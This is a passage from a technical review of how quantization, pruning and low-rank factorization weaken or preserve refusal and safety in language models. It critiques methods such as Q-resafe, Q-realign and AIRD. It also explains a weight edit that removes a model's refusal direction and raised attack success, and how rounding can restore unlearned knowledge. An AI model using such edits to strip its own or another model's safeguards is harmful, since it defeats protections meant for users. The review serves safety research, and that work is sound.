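The main method therefore saves about a quarter of the original's memory, while uniform 8-bit rounding saves half. Of the three mask sizes that the team tested, only the 20% mask produces a model smaller than an 8-bit one, and the difference is slight. The paper doesn't report file sizes or speeds, but reading scattered 16-bit values tends to slow a model down.

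Uniform 8-bit rounding also preserves behaviour better. In the same study, an 8-bit floating-point format changed none of the six safety measures by more than 2.5 points in any of the three models. Kaya likewise found no significant shift in 8-bit builds. A developer who wants the compressed model to behave like the original, and has room for 11 bits per weight, has no reason to use a 60% mask.

A mask is attractive only if it is small. A fair test would compare a 20% mask with a uniform 6-bit or 7-bit build, and a 3% mask with a uniform 5-bit build. Al Hakim and colleagues make neither comparison. They did apply the 60% mask to a GPTQ build of Qwen, where it raised SafetyBench accuracy from 78.1% to 80.7% and lowered attack success on HEx-PHI from 15.0% to 13.7%.

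### Q-resafe repairs the model after rounding

Chen and colleagues' main method instead quantizes every weight, then uses the mask to retrain those that seem to matter for safety.

1. Give each prompt in a dataset to the original model and to the quantized one. Label the original's answer as preferred and the quantized model's answer as rejected.
2. Compute SNIP scores on the quantized model and mark the top 60% of weights.
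3. Train two LoRA matrices, A and B, by direct preference optimization, allowing only the entries that correspond to marked weights to change.
4. Round the product AB to the same low-precision format and add it to the quantized weights.
5. Repeat the scoring every 1,000 steps, because the important weights change during training.

The loss in step 3 rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If π is the model in training, π₀ the quantized model it started from, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one, each prompt contributes

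−log σ( b × [ log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and b is a constant. No human has to label the answers, but the method assumes that the original model's answer is the better one.

Step 3 can also change weights that the mask doesn't mark, because the entry of AB in row i and column j depends on the whole of row i of A and column j of B. If the mask marks the weights at positions (1,1) and (2,2), training the corresponding rows of A and columns of B also changes the weights at (1,2) and (2,1). With 60% of the positions marked, nearly every row and column contains a marked weight, so the restriction could exclude almost nothing. How much it excludes depends on how the method translates the mask into masks for A and B, which the paper doesn't define. The paper also gives the rank of the update as 2,048 in one place and 128 in another.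 At rank 2,048, the two factors of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix together have as many entries as the matrix itself.

The repair works well by the paper's measurements. After training on ordinary UltraChat conversations, the repaired 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled 1.8% of AdvBench requests, compared with 0.3% for the original model and 18.5% for an AQLM version tuned on the same data. Gemma-7B-Instruct fulfilled 10.1%, close to its original 9.2%. At 2 bits, the repaired Llama fulfilled 12.4%, compared with 38.6% for AWQ.

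Q-resafe also kept the attack success rate low when the dataset was harmful. With ten harmful examples, the rate was 13.5% for the repaired Llama and 77.4% for AQLM. But the AQLM model learned the harmful answers in the examples, while Q-resafe used only the prompts and took its preferred answers from the original safe model. Much of the gap therefore comes from ignoring the harmful answers, which any method could do.

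The ablation varies the share of weights that the method may update:

| Share updated | Attack success | Training time, GPU hours | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

The jump to 42.2% shows only that the repair works, because the last row is a model that received no repair. Chen and colleagues take it as evidence that identifying safety-critical weights is crucial. Updating every weight gave the safest model and the best score on MT-Bench, a test of helpful conversation, so leaving weights alone did not protect general ability here. The mask's only visible benefit is a shorter training run, and choosing 60% of the weights at random might have worked as well.

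Another comparison supports this reading. In a 4-bit model made with QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of quantized weights, ordinary preference training without a mask lowered the figure to 2.4%. Q-resafe reached the same figure in about a third of the time (1.2 GPU hours against 3.8). Supervised fine-tuning lowered it only to 26.9%.

### The version that only shields

For AWQ, Chen and colleagues also tried a variant with no retraining. They found the weights with the highest SNIP scores in the original model. These presumably make up 60% of the weights, the paper's default. They kept these weights at 16 bits and rounded the others. They then attacked each version under six sampling settings, and the table averages the results.

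| Build | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| AWQ, 8 bits | 34.6% | 15.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 36.4% | 15.9% |
| AWQ with mask, 4 bits | 25.0% | 10.3% |

Taken at face value, this is the best evidence for shielding. The 4-bit builds with the mask came within a point of the originals, without the overshoot that makes Llama's Korean results hard to interpret.

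The 8-bit row casts doubt on whether rounding error caused the damage. Rounding to 8 bits produces errors about a sixteenth as large as rounding to 4, so most of the damage should have vanished if rounding were the cause. Yet the 8-bit AWQ builds show almost all of it (10.0 of the 11.8 points for Llama). Some other difference between the AWQ builds and the originals may have caused the damage, such as the software that ran them, and the masked builds may have avoided it for reasons unrelated to the mask. Al Hakim and colleagues used the same kind of sampling attack on HEx-PHI and saw almost no damage from AWQ, though on mostly different models. Running a random mask with the same software would test both explanations.

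### Steering the rounding by the model's outputs

A developer can also specify the behaviour to preserve and leave the choice of weights to the quantizer. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, using a method that later versions of the paper call contrastive alignment quantization.

The method builds on OSTQuant, a tool that learns rotations and rescalings to apply before rounding. OSTQuant normally chooses them to keep the rounded model's outputs close to the original model's. Wee and colleagues add the aim of keeping the rounded model's outputs away from those of the base model, the version before chat and safety training.

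Both aims use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If p_chat, p_base and p_Q are the next-token probabilities of the chat model, the base model and the quantized model, the loss is

L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_Q) − α × KL(p_base ‖ p_Q)

The first term covers only the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. In the main experiments, α is 0.75 and the calibration data is 128 samples of Wikipedia text, with no harmful prompts.

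To see what this loss rewards, suppose a reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, and the base model gives it 0.3.

| Quantized model's probability of "Sorry" | KL from chat model | KL from base model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.58 | −0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 1.50 | −1.11 |

The loss is lower at 0.95 than at 0.90, where the quantized model matches the chat model exactly, and it keeps falling as "Sure" becomes less likely. Minimizing the loss therefore favors a model that differs from the base model more than the chat model does. The paper's appendix argues that a version of the loss with α = 1 is lowest when the two models match, but the example contradicts this for α = 1 as well.

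In practice the method can't go far in that direction, because it changes only the rotations and scales, which affect the output only through rounding. Under the first-order argument, it searches for a rounding error in the right direction. Stability also depends on which tokens the loss includes. With α = 1, perplexity rose to about 69,000 when the loss covered the whole vocabulary, but stayed at 8.43 when the tokens were filtered.

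Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding weights alone. They measured safety mainly by accuracy on SafetyBench.

| Model | Chat model, 16 bits | OSTQuant, 4 bits | Contrastive method, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

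The method scored highest among the 4-bit builds of each model, but only Llama-3.1-8B gained more than a point, and that gain depends on the settings. With α at 0.5 instead of 0.75, the score was 58.1. With 50 tokens instead of 500, it was 57.4, slightly below the result without the second term. The team seems to have chosen the best setting using the same benchmark it reported.

SafetyBench is also a poor measure of refusal, since removing the refusal direction from a Llama model left its average score unchanged in Kharinaev and colleagues' tests. For Qwen2-7B, Wee and colleagues also measured attack success on AdvBench and found the contrastive build safer than the other 4-bit builds. On Wikipedia text, much of the difference between a chat model and its base is in style and format, so the second term may preserve chat training in general, including safety.

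### Q-realign uses quantization to restore refusal

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step to restore safety that a model has lost through fine-tuning. It first trains a linear classifier, or probe, on each layer of the original safe model to separate harmful from harmless prompts by their average activations. If h is the activation at some layer, w the probe's weights and c its constant, a positive value of wᵀh + c means the probe classifies the prompt as harmful.

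They then quantize the fine-tuned model with OmniQuant, a tool that learns rescaling factors and the limits at which it clips large weights. For harmless prompts, the loss is the usual error in the layer's output. For harmful prompts it is

λ × log(1 + exp(−(wᵀh + c)))

which shrinks as the activation moves further to the harmful side of the probe. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. The idea is that fine-tuning blurs the model's distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, and that restoring the distinction restores refusal.

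In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca instructions mixed with harmful examples. When harmful examples made up 10% of the data, the model gave harmful replies to 44.2% of AdvBench requests. Q-realign lowered this to 8.7%, compared with 15.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. Q-realign also lowered the rate of harmful replies from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

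These models used 8 bits for both weights and activations. Ordinary 8-bit rounding changes behaviour very little, and the rescaling is exact at full precision, so neither should cut harmful replies by a factor of five. Much of the reduction probably comes from the learned clipping, which changes large weights, or else from the method choosing scales extreme enough to make the rounding coarse. Either way, Q-realign edits the model for safety through the quantizer's settings more than it protects weights from rounding. Its main results show that quantization can repair damage from fine-tuning, but not whether the repaired behaviour would survive at 4 bits. MMLU also doesn't measure whether the model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

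The probes take about ten minutes to train on an ordinary processor, and a developer can reuse them for any model fine-tuned from the same original model. The method processes one layer at a time, so it needs 7 GB of graphics memory and about 40 minutes to process a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card.

### Spreading safety over more neurons

A developer could instead change the model before anyone compresses it. NeuronGuard does this by spreading safety over more neurons, so that it doesn't depend on any small set of them.

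A numerical example shows why this could help. If one neuron sends a signal of 4 through a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to the refusal margin, and a rounding error of 0.1 in that weight shifts the margin by 0.4. If 16 neurons each send a signal of 0.25 through a weight of 0.5, they also add 2 in total, but an error of 0.1 with a random sign in each weight typically shifts the margin by only 0.25 × 0.1 × √16 = 0.1.

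The benefit of spreading safety depends on the errors being unrelated. If all 16 errors had the same sign, the margin would shift by 0.4 again, and Kaya's results for Qwen2.5-3B suggest that real rounding errors can push consistently in one direction. Spreading safety also makes a mask less useful, because a small mask can no longer cover most of the weights that refusal depends on. A developer would therefore have to choose between the two strategies.

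### Which of these could work with a codebook?

The methods differ most in what the person compressing the model needs. A mask requires harmful prompts, general text, one pass of gradients through the full-precision model, and a quantizer that can exempt chosen weights. Q-resafe requires a training run and a safe model, either the original or another well-aligned one, to supply the preferred answers. The contrastive method requires the base model as well as the chat model, so it cannot be used when the developer has released only the chat model. Q-realign requires harmful prompts and the original model from before fine-tuning. If the model's safety is already spread out, the person compressing it needs nothing else, so this is the only option that would help when a volunteer quantizes the model without thinking about safety.

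| Method | Extra storage | Use with a learned codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit mask | 12 bits per protected weight at 4 bits, plus positions | Possible as a separate overlay |
| Q-resafe | None if the update fits the 4-bit grid | Needs new indices or a separately stored update |
| Contrastive loss | None | Could guide the tuning of codewords |
| Q-realign loss | None | Could guide the tuning of codewords, block by block |
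| Safety spread over neurons | None | No change to the quantizer |

A large mask makes little sense with a codebook because the quantizer still stores an index for every group. With a 20% mask, a 2-bit model needs 2 bits per weight for the indices, 3.2 for the protected values and 1 for a bitmap. The total of 6.2 bits per weight is more than three times that of the unmasked model.

Q-resafe's fourth step, which adds an update to the quantized weights, is hard to apply under vector quantization. On a scalar grid, adding a rounded update to a rounded weight can give another allowed value. With vector quantization, the sum of a codeword and an update is usually not a codeword, so the method would have to search for new indices or store the update separately. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a separate 16-bit update adds 1 bit per weight at rank 128 and 16 bits per weight at rank 2,048, which is as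 much as the original matrix uses.

The two methods that constrain behaviour look easier to adapt. AQLM already tunes its codewords by gradient descent to reproduce each block's output, and a developer could add either loss to that step. Tan and colleagues say their method can work with other quantizers that have learnable settings. Sharing one codeword among many groups wouldn't matter, because neither loss depends on keeping a particular weight at a particular value. However, codewords give the training far more freedom than rotations or scales do, since changing them changes the model directly. The contrastive loss would therefore be more likely to overshoot, so a developer would need to check that the model still answers harmless requests.

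## Do protected directions survive quantization and low-rank factorization?

Thousands of weights contribute to a direction in the residual stream, so their rounding errors can partly cancel. If the model is rotated, the direction rotates with it. Quantization seems to change the refusal direction only slightly, at least with the scalar methods researchers have tested. Low-rank factorization is a greater threat because it deletes whole directions from a matrix.

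### Finding and testing a refusal direction

The difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts is a candidate refusal direction. This difference varies across layers and across the token positions between the instruction and the reply, so a model has many candidates. To choose one, Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, looking for a direction that stops refusal when removed, causes refusal when added, and otherwise changes the model little.

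They then ran two tests on the chosen direction. The necessity test removes it at every layer and token position and gives the model 100 harmful requests. If the model stops refusing, refusal depends on the direction. The sufficiency test adds the direction at its own layer and gives the model 100 harmless instructions. If the model starts refusing, the direction is enough to trigger refusal.

A direction can pass both tests without being the only one that matters. *Minionese* (2026) cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing.

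The removal can also be built into the weights. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

This has the same effect as removing the direction from the activations. It raised Llama-2-7B's attack success rate on HarmBench to 79.9% without a system prompt, but the rate was only 22.6% with the default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines.

### Cosines after compression

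Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeated this procedure on compressed versions of Llama2-7B-chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct. They quantized the models with AWQ or the 8-bit LLM.int8(), or set half the weights to zero with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, or Wanda, which removes those with the lowest Wanda scores. They compared each compressed model's refusal direction with the original model's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A refusal direction's source is the layer and token position that gave the best direction.

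| Compression | Llama 2, cosine | Llama 2, source | Llama 3, cosine | Llama 3, source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 0.996 | Same | 0.990 | Same |
| AWQ | 0.996 | Same | 0.994 | Same |
| Wanda, scored on ordinary text | 0.539 | Moved | 0.902 | Same |
| Wanda, scored on refusals | 0.351 | Moved | 0.732 | Moved |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | Moved | – | – |

A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because quantization keeps the original direction.

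The data support this only weakly. The lowest cosines compare vectors from different layers or token positions, which would differ somewhat even within one unchanged model. The only pruned model whose vector came from the same layer and position as the original's also has the highest cosine of the five. The cosine also doesn't predict which pruned model is safest. In Llama 2, magnitude pruning and Wanda scored on refusals gave almost equal cosines, but the magnitude-pruned model fulfilled 60% of plain harmful requests and the Wanda-pruned model 17%, compared with 16% for the original. In both Llamas, Wanda kept the direction closer to the original when scored on ordinary text than when scored on refusals, but left the model more open to adversarial suffixes (24% against 13% in Llama 2, and 13% against 4% in Llama 3).

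Chhabra and Khalili tested no codebook method and give no attack success rates for the quantized models. They rely on an earlier study for the claim that these models are safer. They scored attacks on 100 AdvBench prompts by looking for refusal phrases, and ran the necessity and sufficiency tests on validation sets of only 32 prompts each. They report a 50% compression rate for every method. For a quantizer that would mean 8 bits, but AWQ is normally a 4-bit method, so the 0.996 may be weak evidence about 4-bit rounding.

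### How much of the difference is noise?

A refusal direction is an estimate from a sample of prompts, so two samples give slightly different directions even in the same model. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, argues that a cosine of 0.996 is uninterpretable without knowing how large this sampling effect is. If one splits the prompts into two halves and computes a direction from each, the expected cosine between them is about

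1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts in each class (harmful or harmless) before the split, and d is the number of coordinates. ρ is the distance between the two class averages, divided by the typical spread of one coordinate within a class. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per class, agreement between the halves ranged from 0.979 to 0.994 across layers.

Chhabra and Khalili's set-up describes 128 training prompts per class, though Varshney objects that they don't report the sample size n for their cosines. Putting 128 into the formula with Varshney's largest ρ gives a cosine of 0.967 or 0.987 for Llama-2-7B, depending on how one adjusts ρ for a wider model. The reported cosine of 0.996 is higher than both, so quantization apparently moved the direction less than a new sample of prompts would have.

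The direction does turn at 4 bits. Varshney computed it from 89 prompts per class in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and in simulated quantized copies. Its cosine with the original was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits. Within the 4-bit copy, directions computed from two halves of the prompts had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so noise is unlikely to explain the 0.9647.

A cosine of 0.9647 is a turn of about 15 degrees. Removing the full-precision direction from the 4-bit model would still remove 93% of the 4-bit direction's squared length (0.9647²). Varshney generated 45,000 replies to test whether the full-precision direction still works after quantization. He reports that removing the direction greatly reduced refusal at every precision tested, but withheld the rates because nobody had checked the key-phrase labels against human judgement.

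Other behaviours give similar results. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, computed directions for sentiment and length of reasoning in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The quantized models' directions had cosines with the full-precision directions of 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in NF4, a 4-bit format. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest cosines. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) fitted corrections against toxic text at full precision and applied them to quantized models. NF4 changed the fitted corrections two to four times as much as refitting at full precision did, but the full-precision corrections still reduced toxicity in the quantized models. Methods that act on a direction can apparently tolerate a change in direction of this size.

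A cosine also doesn't measure where the activations lie along the direction. If rounding lowered every prompt's projection by the same amount, neither the difference between the class averages nor the refusal direction would change. But a monitor that flags prompts above a fixed threshold would start missing prompts it used to flag. In Varshney's simulation, a large shift of this kind cut such a monitor's accuracy from 73.5% to 55.0%, and resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When the signal shrank instead, resetting the threshold recovered only 17% to 37%.

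The link to refusal is less direct than the link to a monitor. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding also moves activations along the refusal direction in settings where behaviour doesn't change. The size of the error matters as well as its angle. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, the error that projected 8.2 times more strongly onto one model's refusal direction was also 4.5 times larger overall.

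### AIRD

Chhabra and Khalili's repair for pruned models, Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD), is Arditi and colleagues' weight edit with the sign reversed:

W_new = W + α × rrᵀW

W is one layer's compressed attention or MLP output matrix, and r is the original model's refusal direction. α is 0.02 for attention and 0.01 for the MLP. The edit multiplies the component of W's output along r by 1 + α‖r‖². If r had length one, the edit would strengthen that component by only 1% or 2% in a single layer, so Chhabra and Khalili probably used the unscaled difference vector, whose length they don't report.

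The results are relative changes, which make the effects look larger than they are. In Llama 2 pruned with Wanda on ordinary text, the success rate of adversarial suffixes fell by 41%, from 24 to about 14 prompts in 100. After magnitude pruning, the success rate of plain attacks fell by 20%, from 60 to 48. For Llama 3, most of the reductions amount to one or two prompts, and one, an 18.4% reduction from a rate of 1%, amounts to less than one prompt.

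Accuracy on five question-answering tasks changed by at most two points. These tasks wouldn't detect new refusals of harmless requests, an obvious risk of strengthening the refusal signal. Chhabra and Khalili also didn't apply AIRD to the quantized models.

### What truncation discards

Low-rank factorization usually starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

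W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by σ and outputs the result along u. The u's are perpendicular to one another, as are the v's. The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value σ to the smallest, and truncation keeps the first k. By the Eckart–Young theorem, which *SAFE-SVD* (2026) uses in its derivation, no other matrix of rank k has a smaller sum of squared differences from W. For the truncated matrix, this sum equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values.

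A rank-k factorization of an m × n matrix stores k(m + n) numbers, so it makes a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix smaller only if k is below 2,048. Cutting the parameters of that matrix by 20% means keeping 1,638 of its 4,096 directions and discarding the other 60%.

Many newer methods minimize the error in the layer's outputs instead. With calibration inputs X, *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) gives the objective as

minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖

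where Ŵ is the compressed matrix. The best Ŵ keeps the output directions that are most prominent on the calibration text, the same projection that ActSVD uses to look for safety directions.

Either method can delete a direction that refusal depends on. For example, suppose a 3 × 3 matrix has 10, 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the model refuses if the third output exceeds 2. The first two inputs have a typical size of 1. The third is about 0.1 on ordinary text and 5 on harmful requests, so a harmful request produces a third output of 5. The table shows the result of keeping two of the three directions, assuming uncorrelated inputs.

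| Error the tool minimizes | Energy of the three directions | Directions kept | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | 100, 16, 1 | First and second | Complies |
| In outputs on ordinary text | 100, 16, 0.01 | First and second | Complies |
| In outputs on an equal mixture | 100, 16, 12.5 | First and second | Complies |
| In outputs on harmful requests | 100, 16, 25 | First and third | Refuses |

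In the first case, truncation keeps 99% of the matrix's energy (116 of 117) but removes refusal. Using ordinary text as calibration data makes the third direction look even less important. Harmful requests would have to make up about 64% of the calibration text for the tool to keep the third direction, and the tool would then discard the second direction, which may matter for everything else.

### Must truncation weaken refusal?

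Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, argue that this danger is general. They write the refusal direction in terms of a matrix's output directions:

r̂ = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + …

After truncation, the matrix can write only along the first k of these directions. Its best approximation of r̂ then has a squared error of λ²ₖ₊₁ + λ²ₖ₊₂ + …, which stays the same or grows as k falls. They conclude that stronger compression makes a model less likely to refuse successfully.

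The algebra is correct but does not establish the conclusion. Asante and colleagues assume a safety subspace inside each layer's matrices and credit Arditi and colleagues with finding it. But Arditi and colleagues measured their direction in the residual stream, which is the sum of the token embeddings and the outputs of all earlier layers. If one matrix can no longer write along r̂, others may still do so. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to isolate a safety subspace and failed, which is a further reason for doubt.

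The formula also applies to every direction, not just refusal. Truncating a square matrix to 80% of its original parameter count would remove about 60% of a randomly chosen direction's squared length. Truncation should weaken refusal in particular only if refusal loses more than the signals that compete with it, such as the tendency to follow instructions. Asante and colleagues don't measure the λ's of a real refusal direction, though anyone with the model's weights could do so in minutes.

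The argument also leaves out how strongly the matrix uses each direction. For an input x, the amount it writes along r̂ is

λ₁σ₁(v₁ᵀx) + λ₂σ₂(v₂ᵀx) + …

The discarded terms have the smallest singular values, so the matrix may have written little along the missing part of r̂ even before factorization. In the 3 × 3 example, the discarded direction matters because harmful requests produce an unusually large input there. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models resemble the example.

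### Trust tests on low-rank models

Asante and colleagues compressed the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 base model, which has no chat or safety training, with three methods: plain SVD truncation; FWSVD, which weights the error by each parameter's importance; and BASEL, which chooses directions by their relevance to a task. The percentages below are the share of the sum of singular values that each compressed model keeps, not the share of parameters.

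The privacy test puts personal details such as phone numbers into a conversation and later prompts the model for them. In one version, the prompt begins with examples of refusing such requests. The ethics test prompts the model to judge whether an action is wrong.

| Build | Leaks, no examples | Leaks, after examples of refusing | Refusals, after examples of refusing | Ethics accuracy, no examples | Ethics accuracy, with examples |
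|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7% | 3.3% | 49.3% | 52.9% | 63.1% |
| SVD, 70% | 47.3% | 23.6% | 49.0% | 41.9% | 64.8% |
| SVD, 50% | 56.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 12.8% | 56.7% |
| FWSVD, 70% | 26.3% | 13.3% | 48.3% | 37.8% | 77.2% |
| FWSVD, 50% | 49.2% | 25.1% | 27.4% | 13.7% | 51.0% |
| BASEL, 70% | 42.0% | 21.4% | 8.9% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| BASEL, 50% | 42.4% | 27.3% | 2.3% | 13.5% | 59.4% |

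The refusal rates don't fit well with Asante and colleagues' explanation that damaged safety mechanisms caused the leaks. Without examples in the prompt, the original model refused 2.4% of the time, so lost refusals can account for at most 2.4 points of the 21- to 51-point increase in leaks. With examples, the 70% SVD build refused as often as the original but leaked seven times as often. BASEL lost most of its refusals, but in a base model these refusals largely copy the examples in the prompt, so BASEL may have damaged the copying instead.

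The ethics scores have a similar problem. Guessing between "wrong" and "not wrong" would give about 50%, and the original model barely beats that without examples in the prompt. At the 30% level, the three methods score between 5% and 7.5%. A model that had only lost its moral knowledge would score near 50%, so these builds probably often failed to give a valid answer. With examples, two of the 70% builds beat the original.

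Compression seemed to make the models more robust to adversarial rewording. Uncompressed Qwen-2.5-7B lost between 22 and 63 points of accuracy on three classification tasks when an attacker reworded the inputs, but its 50% SVD version lost at most 2.3 points. Asante and colleagues report only the drop, not the accuracy before the attack, so the compressed model may have lost little because its accuracy was already close to chance.

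The fairness test measured the gap between groups in the share of people the model predicted to earn more than $50,000. The gap was 0.01 percentage points for the original model, 2.0 for SVD at the 70% level and 3.5 for SVD at 30%. For BASEL, it was 0.02 at 50% and 8.3 at 30%. The original model's gap could be so small because it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

The baselines are also uncertain. In a test of whether models reveal memorized emails, the compressed models leaked between 0.002% and 0.8%, compared with 3.99% for the "base" model. Elsewhere in the paper, 3.99% is the figure for a version fine-tuned on maths, and the plain base model leaks 1.91%. If the compressed models were also trained on maths, some of the differences from the base model may come from that training.

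None of these experiments directly tests refusal of harmful requests. The closest test adds jailbreak instructions to the ethics questions, but Asante and colleagues ran it only on uncompressed models. No published study appears to have measured refusal after factorizing a chat model's weights. The evaluations of *SVD-LLM* (2024) and *AA-SVD* (2026) cover perplexity and question answering. *LowRankArena* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares five factorization methods on a common set of tasks, none of which measures refusal.

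Such a test would need care, because many of their compressed models can hardly write coherent text, and a key-phrase test would count the gibberish as successful attacks. Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 9.1 on web text before compression. The five methods raised it to between 17.7 and 1,282 when they kept 80% of the parameters in the compressed layers, and to between 52 and 14,186 when they kept 60%. Shao and colleagues have released more than 3 TiB of compressed models, so other researchers could start with the ones that still work.

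### Keeping a direction in the factors

A developer who knows the refusal direction can add it back as one extra rank. If Ŵ is the compressed version of a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the corrected matrix is

Ŵ′ = Ŵ + r̂ × r̂ᵀ(W − Ŵ)

Multiplying both sides by r̂ᵀ gives r̂ᵀŴ′ = r̂ᵀW, so for any input, the corrected matrix's output has exactly the same component along r̂ as the original's. The correction requires storing one column and one row, or m + n numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is 8,192 numbers, 0.05% of the original.

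Later layers also have to read the direction correctly, so a matrix V that reads from the stream needs the corresponding correction on its input side, V̂ + (V − V̂)r̂r̂ᵀ. Applying both corrections throughout Llama-3-8B would mean storing about 2.6 million extra numbers, or 0.03% of the model's size.

The formula doesn't depend on how Ŵ was made, so it also works when Ŵ comes from a codebook. Storing the correction separately at 16 bits adds about 0.008 bits per weight to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, less than a hundredth of what a scattered 3% mask needs. If the quantizer has rotated the stream, the developer rotates r̂ the same way.

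The correction guarantees the original output along r̂ only when the input is also unchanged, and compressing the model changes the inputs too. One direction may also not be enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds that the directions for safety and policy refusals lie closer to each other than to those for refusals due to missing ability or information. A handful of directions might therefore cover the refusals that matter for safety, and ten would take up only 0.3% of Llama-3-8B. A test should compare them with the same number of random directions, because any extra rank makes the compressed matrix a little more accurate.

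If a developer added safety through a LoRA update, that update is already low-rank. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) trained such an update for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on safety data alone and found that its main directions barely overlapped with those of the original weights. Merging the update into the weights before truncation risks losing it if its singular values are small. Factorizing only the original weights and keeping the update separate would avoid this, but would require storing 32,768 extra numbers for a rank-4 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The update was also trained to work with the original weights, so it may work less well with a compressed version.

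The alternative is to weight the loss by safety data:

minimize ‖(W − Ŵ)X_general‖² + c × ‖(W − Ŵ)X_safety‖²

*LSSF* (2026) uses the second term alone, with harmful queries and safe answers, to find a low-rank part of a model that preserves its safety. Weighting requires no extra parameters or knowledge of the refusal direction, but it favours whatever is prominent in the outputs on harmful prompts, which may be their topic or wording rather than the signal to refuse. It also uses ranks that would otherwise go to general ability. If ten of the 1,638 ranks in an 80% build went to safety, the matrix would lose only its ten least important general directions, but a large c could displace many more.

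## Do safety edits and unlearning survive rounding?

A developer can also make a model safer by editing a few of its matrices, or by training it to lose knowledge it should not have. Both usually change each weight by much less than the gap between two allowed values at 4 bits. In 2024, researchers found that rounding could bring removed knowledge back. Small changes can survive rounding on average even when almost every stored weight stays the same, so the usual explanation, that rounding erases them, is incomplete.

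### How edits and unlearning change the weights

ROME, from 2022, set the pattern for editing single facts. As *COMPKE* (2025) describes it, ROME first traces which MLP layer holds a fact, then makes a rank-one change to that layer. Let k be the vector that reaches the layer's output matrix W when a prompt mentions the subject, and let v be the output that would lead to the new answer. The edit is

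W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. ROME picks u so that typical other inputs have little component along it, which keeps their outputs nearly the same. Its successor, MEMIT, solves for many edits at once and, according to *SAKE* (2025), can spread them over several consecutive layers, each contributing a roughly equal part. The safety edit of Wang and colleagues uses gradient descent to retrain one matrix of the same kind, an MLP output matrix.

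Unlearning starts from a forget set, the text whose influence should go, and a retain set, the text whose influence should stay. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and lowers the probability of the forget set. Without a limit, it can ruin the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is gentler. If p is the probability that the model gives a passage and p₀ the probability the original model gave it, the loss is

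−(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(p/p₀))

where σ is the same function as in Q-resafe's loss and β is a constant. The loss flattens once p is far below p₀, so training stops pushing. Developers usually add a constraint on the retain set, either ordinary training on it or a penalty for changing the model's predictions there.

### Knowledge that came back at 4 bits

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six such methods on MUSE, an unlearning benchmark. Its BOOKS part uses a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the Harry Potter novels (the forget set) and on fan-wiki pages about them (the retain set). A second model, fine-tuned only on the wiki pages, shows what successful unlearning would look like. The scores measure how much the model's text overlaps with the true continuation of a passage or the correct answer to a question.

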